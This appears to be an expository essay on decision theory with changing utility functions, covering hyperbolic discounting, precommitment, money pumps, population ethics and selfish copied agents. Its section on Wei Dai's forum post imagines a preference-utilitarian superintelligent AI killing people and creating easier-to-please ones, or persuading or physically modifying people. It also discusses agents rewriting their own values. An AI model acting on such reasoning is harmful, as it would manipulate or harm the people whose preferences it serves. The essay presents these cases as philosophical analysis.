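# Utility functions that change over time: regretted bets, self-modification and precommitment

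## When a change in what an agent wants is an inconsistency

Decision theory describes an agent by what it believes and what it wants. A utility function represents what the agent wants by giving each way the world could go a number, which is higher for the ways the agent prefers. In the textbook case the function stays the same for the agent's whole life, but economists and philosophers have also studied agents whose function changes. A person may weigh pleasures by how soon they come, care only about the people who exist at the moment of decision, or start to favour one person on learning "that one is me". Such an agent can make a plan that it will later drop, or a bet that it will later pay to cancel. If it foresees this, it may want to restrict its own later choices or rewrite its own later preferences.

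Writers disagree about what the agent should do. Some advise it to lock in its current utility function, while others advise it to accept that its preferences will change and plan around that. Others propose that it choose one policy at the outset and keep to it, or that it give weight to its preferences at every time. Some philosophers hold that the change is not a problem.

Shefrin (2025) remarks that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time. In much of what looks like a change of utility function, the function itself has not changed.

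### Utility, decision trees and time

Suppose an agent gives a dry walk a utility of 10, an afternoon at home 6 and a wet walk 0. To choose under uncertainty, it calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. With a 30% chance of rain, walking has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent walks. With a 50% chance, the expected utility of walking falls to 5, so the agent stays at home. Doubling all the utilities or adding 100 to each wouldn't change the agent's choices, because only the relative spacing of the numbers matters.

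A decision tree lays out such a problem in order of time. The branches at a choice node are the agent's options, and those at a chance node are the possible events, each with its probability. A path from the root to the tip of a branch is one complete history. Utilities belong to whole histories, including the parts that are already past when the agent makes a later choice.

Let U_t be the function the agent uses to rank whole histories when it decides at time t. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) wrote a consumer's preferences in a similar way, as a ranking of consumption paths over an entire period, with a subscript for the date from which the consumer evaluates them.

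Take a choice node n that the agent may reach at a later time t′, with options a and b. The agent is dynamically inconsistent if

E[U_t | n, a] > E[U_t | n, b] but E[U_t′ | n, a] < E[U_t′ | n, b],

where E stands for expected utility, worked out in both cases with the information that the agent will have at n. In words, the agent prefers now that it do a in that situation, and will prefer b when the situation comes. The options and the information are the same on both sides, and only the utility function differs.

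Holding the information fixed rules out the most common mistake, which is to treat a choice changed by new information as a change in what the agent wants. Suppose that at breakfast the agent expects a 30% chance of rain and plans to walk, but at noon a new forecast gives 50% and it stays in. Its utilities of 10, 6 and 0 have not changed, and at breakfast it would already have approved of staying in on such a forecast. If its plan at breakfast had been to walk unless the forecast got worse, staying in would have been part of that plan. What it wants would have changed if the forecast had stayed the same and at noon it ranked an afternoon at home above a dry walk. An observer can find it hard to tell these cases apart. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, an article on experiments that let people revise a choice after learning more, concludes that such designs rarely establish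 inconsistency without strong further assumptions.

An agent's preferences can also seem inconsistent over time when the options are described too narrowly. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, imagines someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows that she will drink some in nine days. She therefore wants wine today but not in ten days. When the tenth day comes, she will still want none because she had a glass the day before, so her earlier and later selves agree. Her preferences seem to reverse only if we compare "wine" with "no wine" and leave out what she drinks on the days before and after.

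### Discounting and the reversal of plans

The standard example of real inconsistency concerns delay. Let an agent value a sum of money that will arrive in d days at

value = amount / (1 + 0.2 × d).

Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. Offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow, the agent takes the 100, since tomorrow's 110 is worth only 110 / 1.2 = 91.7 to it. Offered 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days, it prefers the 110, because today it values the two at 14.3 and 15.3.

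These two answers do not yet conflict, because they concern different pairs of payments. The conflict arises thirty days later, when the agent applies its formula again, counting from the new "today". It is ranking the same two payments as a month ago and has learned nothing new, but it now wants the 100. The table shows this pair at shorter and shorter delays, and adds an agent who discounts exponentially, multiplying by 0.9 for each day of delay.

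| Days until the 100 arrives | Hyperbolic: 100 | Hyperbolic: 110 a day later | Exponential: 100 | Exponential: 110 a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

For the hyperbolic agent, an extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by about 17% if the reward would otherwise be immediate, and by under 3% if it is already thirty days away. A 10% premium makes up for the smaller loss but not the larger one, so the agent's preference reverses when the 100 is five days away. For the exponential agent, an extra day always reduces the value by 10%, so the 110 is worth 99% of the 100 at every distance and the preference never changes.

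The exponential agent also measures delays from the moment of choice, so its weights change as time passes. But after s days, the value of every remaining payment has been multiplied by the same factor, 1/0.9^s. This doesn't change any of the agent's choices, just as doubling all the utilities doesn't in the walking example.

Strotz proved that no other rule has this property. His consumer spreads a fixed stock over a fixed period, weights each date by its distance from the present, and may reconsider at any moment. The consumer will confirm his old plan every time only if the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same as the present moves, which requires a constant proportional discount rate. The theorem covers weights based on distance. A person may also care more about champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. That weight depends on the calendar date, so it doesn't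 change as the date approaches and gives him no reason to revise his plans.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, took the matter apart further with three properties:

- Preferences are *stationary* if, on any one day, the ranking of two dated payments survives when both move back by the same delay.
- They are *time invariant* if the agent ranks payments in the same way on every day, with delays counted from that day.
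- They are *time consistent* if the ranking of two payments on fixed dates is the same whenever one asks.

Any two of these imply the third. Today, a stationary agent ranks payments 30 and 31 days away the same way it ranks payments now and tomorrow. If it is also time invariant, it will rank "now" and "tomorrow" the same way on day 30, so it keeps to its plan. The hyperbolic agent in the table is time invariant but not stationary, which is why it breaks its plan. If it had kept counting from the original day 0, it would have been neither stationary nor time invariant, but it would have been consistent. Schwarz objects that the result tacitly assumes the value of a payment doesn't depend on what comes before and after it. His wine drinker fails both stationarity and time invariance, though her earlier and later selves don't disagree.

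Halevy also tested the properties on students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between an immediate payment of $10 or $100 and a slightly different sum a week later, then made the same choice for payments four weeks off, and chose again when the four weeks had passed. More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those were stationary, and about half of the inconsistent ones were stationary. The usual test, in which people answer everything on a single day, would therefore have classed some consistent students as inconsistent and missed many of the inconsistent ones. The sums were small and the delays short, and Halevy names an unforeseen need for cash as one reason a student's choices might shift, which would be a change of circumstances rather than of taste.

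### How an agent may meet its own change of mind

Strotz described three kinds of people in this position. The "spendthrift" does not notice the problem and always follows whatever plan looks best at the moment. The precommitter notices it and removes his later options or attaches a penalty to them. The "thrifty" man also notices it but cannot bind himself, so he rejects every plan he would later disobey and picks the best of the rest.

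Later writers use slightly different terms. A *naive* chooser acts on the plan that looks best now and ignores that their preferences will change. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts the change and picks the best plan among those they will actually carry out. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even though their preferences have changed. Strotz has no resolute type. The idea comes from philosophers such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out their case for it.

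On day 30, the hyperbolic agent can choose freely between 100 that day and 110 a day later. A naive agent spends the month expecting 110, then takes the 100. A sophisticated agent knows from the start that it will take the 100. On day 0 it would pay a little under 1 to lock in the 110, and commitment devices are practical versions of such a lock. Without one, it budgets for 100. A resolute agent waits for the 110, although on day 30 it would prefer to take the 100.

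He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, doubt that these agents can be ranked, even to put the naive one last, because the agent's own standard changes from one date to the next and there is no common standard for judging between them. They cite a result by O'Donoghue and Rabin in which foresight does harm. When the reward is immediate, the sophisticated agent is more likely than the naive one to take it too early, and ends up with less long-run utility. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, also point out that not every agent who puts the present first wants to bind itself.

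### Money pumps and Dutch books

Philosophers often argue that a pattern of preferences is irrational by showing that a trader could exploit it. In a money pump, the agent makes a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, and is certain to end up worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic case, in which Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade to one he prefers. He starts with C and $100, trades for B, then A, then C again, and ends up with his original computer and $97.

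Alex's preferences are circular but never change. A money pump can also exploit preferences that change over time. Suppose the hyperbolic agent holds a claim to 100 on day 30. On day 0 it pays 0.50 to exchange this for 110 on day 31, because it values the improvement at about 1. On day 30 it pays 5 to change back, because it prefers the remaining 95 now to 110 a day later, which it values at 91.7. It ends up with its original claim, less 5.50. This works on a naive agent, but a sophisticated one that expected the second offer would refuse the first. For circular preferences like Alex's, however, some variants of the pump exploit even an agent who correctly foresees every offer.

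A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely and no rain is also 60% likely will pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it rains, and 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it does not. He pays 120 in total and collects 100 whether or not it rains. A Dutch book needs an uncertain event and usually exploits inconsistent probabilities, whereas the money pump exploits the way an agent ranks things and needs no uncertainty. A bookmaker can sell some of the bets before the agent learns something and the rest afterwards, which is why Dutch books come up in the debate about agents whose utility function depends on what they know.

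### Regret without inconsistency

An agent regrets a choice when its present utility function ranks that choice below another that was open at the time. In *The Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2000) showed that an agent can regret a choice without being inconsistent, even in the exponential discounting model that is standard in economics.

In their model an agent divides resources between two periods. In period 1 it maximizes

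U₁ = u(C₁) + β u(C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are consumption in the two periods and β, at most 1, is the discount factor for the future. In period 2 it looks back on the whole stretch and judges by

U₂ = δ u(C₁) + u(C₂),

where δ is the weight it gives to consumption that is over. The two functions rank all histories alike only if δ = 1/β. With β = 0.9 the agent would have to care about 11% more for last period's dinner than for the one on the table. Stretched over a life, as Caplin and Leahy put it, a thirty-year-old would have to care more about an apple eaten at age three than about an apple today.

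Suppose instead that the agent discounts the past as it does the future, so that δ = 0.9 too, and that u is the logarithm. With 190 units to divide and no interest, it consumes 100 in period 1 and leaves 90. In period 2 it wishes that it had consumed 90 and left 100. But the first 100 are gone, so it consumes the remaining 90, as it had planned. Although U_t has changed, the agent is not dynamically inconsistent. The histories it can still bring about all share the same past, and its earlier and later functions rank those histories the same way.

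Caliendo and Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, calculated how large such regret might be in a simple model of lifetime saving. A man makes his plan at 25, never departs from it, and lives to 80. He earns 1 unit a year until he retires at 65 and 0.4 a year after that. The interest rate is 1%, he discounts the future at 2% a year, and there is no uncertainty. If at 65 he also discounts the past at 2% a year, he wishes he had saved about three times as much. If he gives past years the same weight as the present one, he wishes he had saved about twice as much. He has no regret only if the weight he gives past years grows by 2% for each year further back.

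The logic is sound, but the size of the regret depends on how much people care about their past consumption, which can't be inferred from their choices because no choice alters the past. If the man gave the past no weight, he would wish he had consumed nothing for forty years, but it is hard to treat that wish as evidence that he saved too little. Caplin and Leahy rely mostly on introspection. They observe that people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than face it this evening, and that people forget old meals. They also cite a survey in which people looking back on their lives most regretted not having spent more time on education, where the burdens come early and the rewards late. That fits their account, but it would fit equally well if the young had misjudged what education would bring them.

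## Agents that count only the people who now exist

An agent's utility function can also change because the people it serves change. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that satisfies people's preferences most fully overall. Anyone building an agent on this principle must decide whose preferences to count. Wei Dai (2010) considered two answers for a superintelligent AI in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found a problem with each.

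### Everyone in the history, or everyone alive

The first answer is to count everyone who exists at any time in a possible history w:

U(w) = the sum of w's utilities according to everyone who exists in w.

The trouble with U goes back to 2007, when a member of a utilitarian forum asked whether it would be easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. An agent that maximizes U might kill everyone alive and create people who are easier to please, or it might persuade the living to be content with what they have. Suppose ten people are alive and the agent can bring each of them to a utility of 6, for a total of 60. It could instead kill them, at −20 each, and create a hundred undemanding people who get 10 each. The dead are still part of the history, so their −200 counts, but the new people's 1,000 brings the total to 800.

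People disagree more about persuasion than about killing. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it sometimes seems right to satisfy people by changing what they want. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy woman abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but leave her better satisfied over her lifetime. The post argues that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would rather not take it. Hal Finney replied to Wei Dai that persuasion wouldn't be a disaster, since there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade people. Wei Dai answered that the AI would then modify people physically.

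His second answer counts fewer people:

U′(w) = the sum of w's utilities according to everyone who exists at the time of decision.

The hundred newcomers don't exist when the agent decides, so killing the ten scores −200 and looking after them scores 60. To rule out persuasion as well, the agent must consider only the preferences that living people have now, and ignore any it could give them. In the discussion under *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Stuart Armstrong proposed such a rule and applied it to a tribe without industry. The AI would use the tribe's present preferences to decide whether to industrialise it. If the AI went ahead, it would serve the tribe's new preferences from then on. Another commenter pointed out that if the AI freezes a dying person to save her life, she has no current preferences while frozen, so the rule lets the AI disregard her.

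In the notation U_t, the new rule is

U_t(w) = the sum of u_i(w) over every person i alive at time t,

where u_i is person i's utility function. A birth adds a term to the sum and a death removes one. Consider someone who wants a burial, a case that a reader raised about a similar proposal. While she lives, the agent prefers histories in which she gets one. Once she is dead her wish has no weight, and if the burial would cost the living anything, the agent skips it. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to pay the undertaker while she was still alive.

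Mitchell Porter objected that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time. For example, one could score each moment of a history by the satisfaction of the people alive at that moment, then add up the scores. This single function would never change, but it would count the hundred newcomers from the start, for every moment of their lives, so it would bring back the reward for replacing people. U′ avoids that reward only because it leaves out people who don't yet exist, which is also why it changes when they arrive.

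### Alice, Bob and a birth that everyone expects

*Total Utility is Illusionary*, another forum post, recommends much the same rule to a government. At each decision, the government should consider only what its present constituents stand to gain or lose, so that it doesn't keep adding citizens until all of them are miserable. A commenter asked whether such a government would want to modify itself to keep ignoring future people even after they are born. Someone answered no, and another participant replied with an example.

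Alice is alive and Bob is not yet born. The agent chooses u or v before Bob's birth, and x or y after it. Options u and x each give Alice 1 and Bob nothing, while v and y each give Bob 2 and Alice nothing. (Option v might be an orchard that only Bob will live to enjoy.) Before the birth, the agent ranks the four possible paths by Alice's total. After the birth, it ranks them by Alice and Bob's combined total.

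| Path | Alice | Bob | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, then x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| u, then y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| v, then x | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| v, then y | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Bob's birth reverses the agent's whole ranking. Suppose the agent has taken u. Before the birth, it preferred to follow u with x, by 2 to 1. After the birth, it prefers y, by 3 to 2. The agent is dynamically inconsistent because its preference changed without new information. It already knew that Bob would be born and what he would like.

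If the agent can't bind itself, it takes u and then y. After the birth it regrets u, since v followed by y would have given 4 instead of 3, but it doesn't regret y. If it can bind itself before the birth, it takes u and commits to x, which gives Alice 2, the most she can get. Once Bob is born, the agent ranks that path last and regrets both u and the commitment. Binding makes the later regret worse, since the agent falls short of its new best path by 2 instead of 1. It could avoid all later regret by taking v and then y, but before the birth it likes that path least.

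No path in the table beats "u, then y" on both rankings, but one does with a second set of numbers from the same thread.

Several commenters pointed out that living people already care about people who will be born later. Suppose Alice values each unit of Bob's satisfaction at 0.3 of a unit of her own. Before the birth, y is worth 0.6 and x is worth 1, so the agent still wants to commit to x. If she valued Bob's satisfaction at more than half her own, the agent would choose v and y from the start, and the birth wouldn't change its choices. Its utility function would still change, because after the birth Bob's satisfaction would count twice, once through Alice's concern for him and once directly.

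### Paying for a lock and paying to undo it

Nobody in the thread tries to make money from this agent, but a trader could do so with the same numbers. Suppose the trader sells the agent a lock that forces it to choose x, and later sells it the key. Each fee is 0.9 and comes out of Alice's own utility, so it counts in full before and after the birth.

| What happens | Alice | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
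| No trades: u, then y | 1 | 3 |
| The agent buys the lock and keeps it: u, then x | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The agent buys the lock, then the key: u, then y | −0.8 | 1.2 |

Before the birth, the agent compares 1.1 with 1 and buys the lock. After the birth, it compares 1.2 with 1.1 and buys the key. It has spent 1.8 to follow the same path it would have followed if it had bought neither, and it is worse off according to both of its utility functions.

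The agent falls for this only if it predicts its own change of preference but fails to predict that the trader will come back with the key. If it didn't expect to choose y after the birth, it would see no use for a lock. If it foresees the trader's return as well, it refuses the first trade, because buying the lock would leave Alice with −0.8, whereas refusing it leaves her with 1. It then takes u and y at no cost.

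If nobody can undo the lock, the second trade cannot happen. The agent pays 0.9 once and gets the lock it paid for, and Alice ends up with 1.1, slightly more than she would have had without it. After the birth the agent regrets the purchase, because it now values its path at 1.1 and could have had one worth 3.

After the birth, switching from x to y is worth only 1 to the agent, so a lock whose key costs more than 1 works as well as a lock with no key. An agent that foresees everything will therefore buy the lock only if undoing it is impossible or costs more than 1. Strotz's precommitter attaches this kind of penalty to his later options.

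### Choosing whether someone will exist

In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about the value of different populations, Greaves distinguishes two views that give priority to existing people. Presentism holds that only people who exist now matter, while necessitarianism holds that the people who matter are those who will exist whichever option the agent takes. U′ is a presentist function. Bob will be born whatever the agent does, so a necessitarian agent would count him before his birth, choose v and then y, and not need a lock.

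Presentism has few serious defenders, if any. Greaves gives a case in which one option leads to a future population with blissful lives and the other to an equally large population of different people with hellish lives. None of these people exists yet, so the two options are equally good under presentism. A reader of *Total Utility is Illusionary* raised a more everyday difficulty. Suppose a couple could pay for a technology that would protect their future baby from serious genetic conditions. The parents' wish for a healthy child gives the technology some value, but the child's interest adds nothing until the child exists, so a couple following presentism would probably pay too little.

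Necessitarianism has its own problem when the agent's choice determines who will exist. Broome's half of *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton 1994) gives an example. Parents with one child are deciding whether to have a second and, if so, how to divide their resources. Everyone else fares the same in all three outcomes.

| Outcome | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| No second child | 5 | – |
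| Second child, unequal shares | 6 | 1 |
| Second child, equal shares | 4 | 4 |

Before conception the second child neither exists nor is certain to exist, so presentists and necessitarians both count only the first child. They rank unequal shares best and equal shares worst. After the birth both children count, and equal shares have the higher total, 8 to 7. Parents who expected to carry out the unequal plan would have the second child and then share equally, which is the outcome they had ranked last. If they foresaw this, they would stop at one child. Giving the unborn child some weight doesn't necessarily prevent the reversal. At half weight, unequal shares still have the higher total before conception, 6.5 to 6, and the reversal disappears only when the weight reaches two-thirds.

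Broome used the case to question a theory of the economist Partha Dasgupta, on which each population has its own ranking of outcomes and gives extra weight to its own members. Broome finds it plausible that if the parents could fix the shares before conception, they ought to choose equal ones, even though the existing population's ranking favours unequal ones. If he is right, that ranking doesn't determine what the existing population ought to do, and Broome says he no longer knows what it means to call an outcome better relative to a population. His argument also suggests that the ranking held by the agent with U′ before the birth was mistaken, and that a lock would only preserve the mistake.

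The same shift appears in economic models of government. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) describe governments that each last one period and maximize a weighted sum of the utilities of the living generations. People live for two periods. Today's government cares about today's young, who will be old in the next period, but gives no weight to those who will be born then. The next government will care about both, so from today's point of view it will transfer too little to the old and save too much. Like Alice's agent before the birth, today's government would like to bind its successor, in this case by raising those transfers in advance. If it cannot control them, it has an incentive to distort current investment to change its successor's income.

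Many people believe that there is a reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a happy one for its own sake. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreative asymmetry, and Nakamura (2026), in a conference abstract, derives it from a requirement of dynamic consistency. An agent that counts only existing people illustrates the idea. Beforehand, it gives no weight to a possible miserable life (at −5) or a possible happy one (at +5). If it creates the miserable person, she then counts, and the agent regrets creating her. If it doesn't create the happy person, nobody comes into existence whose interests would make it regret that. A rule against doing what one will later judge wrong therefore forbids creating the miserable life and permits not creating the happy one.

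### Why a total over everyone who ever lives stays the same

On the total view, one history is better than another if the total well-being of everyone who ever lives in it is greater. As Greaves notes, population axiology compares whole histories of the universe, from the remote past to the remote future. Who counts depends on the history, not on the date of evaluation, so Bob counts before his birth and Alice still counts after her death. An agent with this view uses the last column of the Alice and Bob table throughout. It takes v and then y, regrets neither, and wouldn't pay for a lock.

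Uncertainty about who will exist doesn't change this. If Bob has a 30% chance of being born, v is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in expectation and u is worth 1, so the agent takes u. If Bob is born, the agent takes y and wishes it had known he would be. But it had always planned to take y in that case, so only its information has changed. Hammond (2020) defends the more general claim that maximizing expected total utility, discounted only for the risk of extinction, is dynamically consistent even when the size of each generation is a matter of choice, provided that each person's utility is bounded above and below.

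Economists had already connected the problem to the choice of social objective. In *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes*, Calvo and Obstfeld (1988) showed that some ways of adding up welfare across generations make a planner's best plan inconsistent over time, for the reasons Strotz had given. In an earlier working paper, *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, they suggested restrictions on social preferences that avoid this.

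The total view is stable, but many people find its rankings hard to accept. U is the total view applied to the satisfaction of preferences, so the plan to replace ten people with a hundred still scores 800 against 60. Adding a moral rule against killing would still leave the agent with a reason to create people. In the case of the two children, the total view ranks equal shares (8) above having no second child (5), although this makes the first child worse off and benefits nobody already alive. Jan Narveson, quoted by Greaves, expressed the opposing intuition: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

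On a larger scale, the same addition leads to what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Under the total view, for any population, however well off, there is a better one made up of more people whose lives are barely worth living. For example, a thousand people at a well-being of 100 have a total of 100,000, but two hundred thousand people at 1, with lives barely worth living, have 200,000.

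Someone who rejects this can still have an equally stable utility function by ranking histories by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, as long as the dead stay in the average. But averaging can, oddly, favor adding one bad life over adding several good ones. If ten people are at 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 75. Averaging also fails to make adding a happy person neutral, unless her well-being equals the average.

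Some theories keep the neutrality by minimizing total harm, where a person's harm in an outcome is how far she falls short of the best she could have had. For the two children, total harm is 1 with no second child, 2 with equal shares and 3 with unequal shares, so the parents stop at one child. If they had a second anyway, they would still prefer equal shares. On this measure, the ranking can change only while the remaining options differ in who will exist. But the measure makes Greaves's blissful and hellish futures equally good, since nobody in either could have been better off.

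## Agents whose concern narrows when they learn who they are

An agent's utility function can change even if nobody is born or dies, sometimes just because the agent learns something. Most learning, such as hearing a new weather forecast, changes only the agent's beliefs. But learning which person it is can also change what a selfish agent cares about. As long as it could be any of several people, it has a stake in how all of them fare. When it finds out which one it is, it loses interest in the others.

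Such an agent's preferences are indexical, meaning they concern "me", "here" or "now", so what satisfies them depends on who holds them and when. Two people who both want "the last seat for me" have the same preference in one sense, but want different outcomes.

### Two copies who don't know their room

Suppose a machine copies a selfish agent in its sleep and leaves one copy in Room 1 and the other in Room 2. Both wake with the same memories, and neither can see a room number. The copy in Room 1 may pay 1, and if it does, the copy in Room 2 receives 3. Each copy thinks it is equally likely to be in either room, so if whoever is in Room 1 pays, each expects to gain

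0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1.

Both copies favour this arrangement. Then each learns its room number, and the copy in Room 1 refuses to pay.

| What happens | Copy in Room 1 | Copy in Room 2 | Value to either copy before it knows its room | Value to the copy that knows it is in Room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The copy in Room 1 pays | −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

When the agent learns which room it is in, its utility function U_t changes, even though it learns nothing about the whole histories that U_t ranks. It already knew that there were two copies and what each would get. Unlike a weather forecast, "You are in Room 1" doesn't make some histories more probable than others, because Room 1 has an occupant in every history. If v₁ and v₂ are the amounts that go to the two rooms, the agent ranked histories by 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ before it knew its room, and the copy in Room 1 now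 ranks them by v₁ alone. If we let utilities attach to a history together with a position in it, we can instead say that only the agent's beliefs have changed, since it always wanted money for itself and has now found out which copy it is.

On either description, the agent wants the copy in Room 1 to pay, but will refuse if it turns out to be that copy. Each copy would therefore buy a lock that forces the payment for any fee f below 1, since it expects 1 − f with the lock. Once the copy in Room 1 has seen its number, it would pay up to 1 for the key. If a trader sells each copy the lock for 0.4 and then sells the copy in Room 1 the key for 0.8, that copy ends up with −1.2 and the copy in Room 2 with −0.4. Without the trades, both would have had 0.

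The lock has to bind both copies. Suppose a copy could bind only itself and thought its choice had no bearing on the other's. By binding itself, it would lose 1 if it was in Room 1 and gain nothing if it was in Room 2, because the 3 depends on the other copy's payment. A selfish copy would decline. So the two copies must sign a joint contract, the original must sign before the machine copies it, or each copy must reason that the other, being identical, will make the same choice.

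### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asked how one could build a selfish agent, hoping the answer would help explain human selfishness. He described three designs.

- A *perception-based* agent cares only about what it perceives. His example is AIXI, a theoretical AI that tries to maximize the reward arriving through its own inputs.
- A *fixed-description* agent cares about the state of the world, but its utility function contains a detailed description of one individual, written in when the agent was made, and gives that individual special weight.
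- A *narrowing* agent also cares about the state of the world. It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The copies in the two rooms behave like narrowing agents. Before they see their room numbers, they have made the same observations, and each gives weight to both copies. Once one copy sees "Room 1", it stops giving weight to the copy that saw "Room 2".

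According to Wei Dai, the perception-based and narrowing agents are not reflectively consistent. His original reason was that both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent does better on average if it is disposed to pay after losing a coin toss. In reply to a reader, he later gave a simpler case. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist thinks it equally likely to become either copy. The generous choice is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to it and the selfish choice 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it wants the chooser to be generous. But a chooser that is still an egoist will take the 1 unit for itself, so the original has a reason to change its utility function before the copying.

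The fixed-description agent avoids this problem, but its behaviour depends on the description. If the description fits both copies equally well, the agent cares about both before and after, and the chooser gives the other copy its 2 units. If the description picks out one copy, for instance by the room it will wake in, the agent favours that copy throughout. The other copy then isn't selfish, because it serves the favoured copy.

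Wei Dai doubts that human selfishness works this way from birth, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. One reader replied that the brain needs only a pointer. A memory address refers to whatever its computer stores at that location, and still refers to the right data if someone moves the whole computer. In the same way, "the person I am" could pick out one individual without describing them. This seems to explain ordinary selfishness well, but it doesn't help with copying. Both copies inherit the same pointer, which refers to a different person in each, so the chooser still prefers its own 1 unit.

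The same reader pointed out that caring about one individual is stable when that individual isn't the agent. A bodyguard devoted to Ann doesn't change his aims when he learns which room he is in. Wei Dai replied that he meant concern for an individual who happens to be oneself. The instability comes from that individual being the agent, not from partiality towards one person.

A narrowing agent that judged itself by its present standards would make its current selfish values permanent, becoming a fixed-description agent. Wei Dai thinks humans might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to restore their earlier values. If they went back to the values they had before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. He also considers keeping the "irrational" arrangement, since people might value making decisions in a way that isn't too alien,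 but he reaches no conclusion. In 2023, he still put the reflective inconsistency of indexical values first on his list of open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Updateless decision theory, which has the agent choose one policy in advance, avoids the problem only because it assumes that the agent has no indexical values.

### A ticket that pays on tails

In the two-room example, the agent knew how many copies there were. If the number of copies is uncertain, the amount a copy will pay for a bet depends on how it weighs its own gains against the other copies' gains.

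In a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, in Room 1. On tails it creates two identical people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The rooms look the same from the inside. Philosophers disagree about how likely a person who wakes in one of these rooms should think tails is. Some answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and someone was bound to wake either way. Others answer 2/3, because two of the three possible wakings happen on tails. The disagreement is better known from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which replaces the copying with a drug that erases one woman's memory between two wakings.

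Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets the probabilities aside and asks what the copies should do. He observes that long-run frequencies don't settle the dispute. If the machine ran a million times and every copy guessed tails, about two-thirds of the copies would be right, but only half of the runs would contain a right guess. Probabilities alone don't determine a decision either. If copies want to maximize their total winnings, a copy that assigns tails a probability of 2/3 and takes responsibility only for its own choice will make the same bets as one that assigns tails 1/2 and takes responsibility for both copies' choices.

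Suppose each copy can pay x for a ticket that pays 1 on tails. Because the copies are identical, either all of them buy or none does. If they buy, the one copy on heads loses x, and each of the two copies on tails gains 1 − x.

An agent that adds up the copies' gains counts the tails gain twice. Its expected utility from buying is

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

which is positive when x is below 2/3. An agent that averages the copies' gains counts the tails gain once, since the average of two equal gains is the same as either. Its expected utility is

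0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x,

which is positive when x is below 1/2. At a price of 0.60, the adding agent expects to gain 0.10 and buys, while the averaging agent expects to lose 0.10 and doesn't. They agree that the coin is fair and differ only in what they want.

The averaging agent's price also depends on whom it includes in the average. Armstrong notes that if it includes a large population of outsiders, it starts to behave like the adding agent. With 98 outsiders, two winners on tails raise the average by 2(1 − x)/100, one loser on heads lowers it by x/99, and the agent will pay up to about 0.66. The extra copy on tails hardly changes the population size, so two people's gains raise the average nearly twice as much as one person's would.

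### What a selfish copy should pay

For agents who add or average, Armstrong relies on a principle of consistency. If two copies have the same knowledge and the same preferences, neither would give up anything of value to change what the other will do in a given situation. The principle doesn't apply to selfish copies, because each wants the money for itself and so their preferences differ.

Armstrong deals with selfish copies by analogy with the averaging agent. A selfish copy that buys the ticket loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, the same amounts as the averaging agent, and doesn't care what any other copy gets. Armstrong proposes that agents should decide two problems alike when the problems have the same possible worlds, linked choices and utilities. On this principle, selfish copies pay up to 1/2. He reaches the same price by treating a selfish copy as an even mixture of one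 that shares the other copy's aims and one that opposes them. On tails, the other copy's gain counts for the agent in one half of the mixture and equally against it in the other, so it cancels out.

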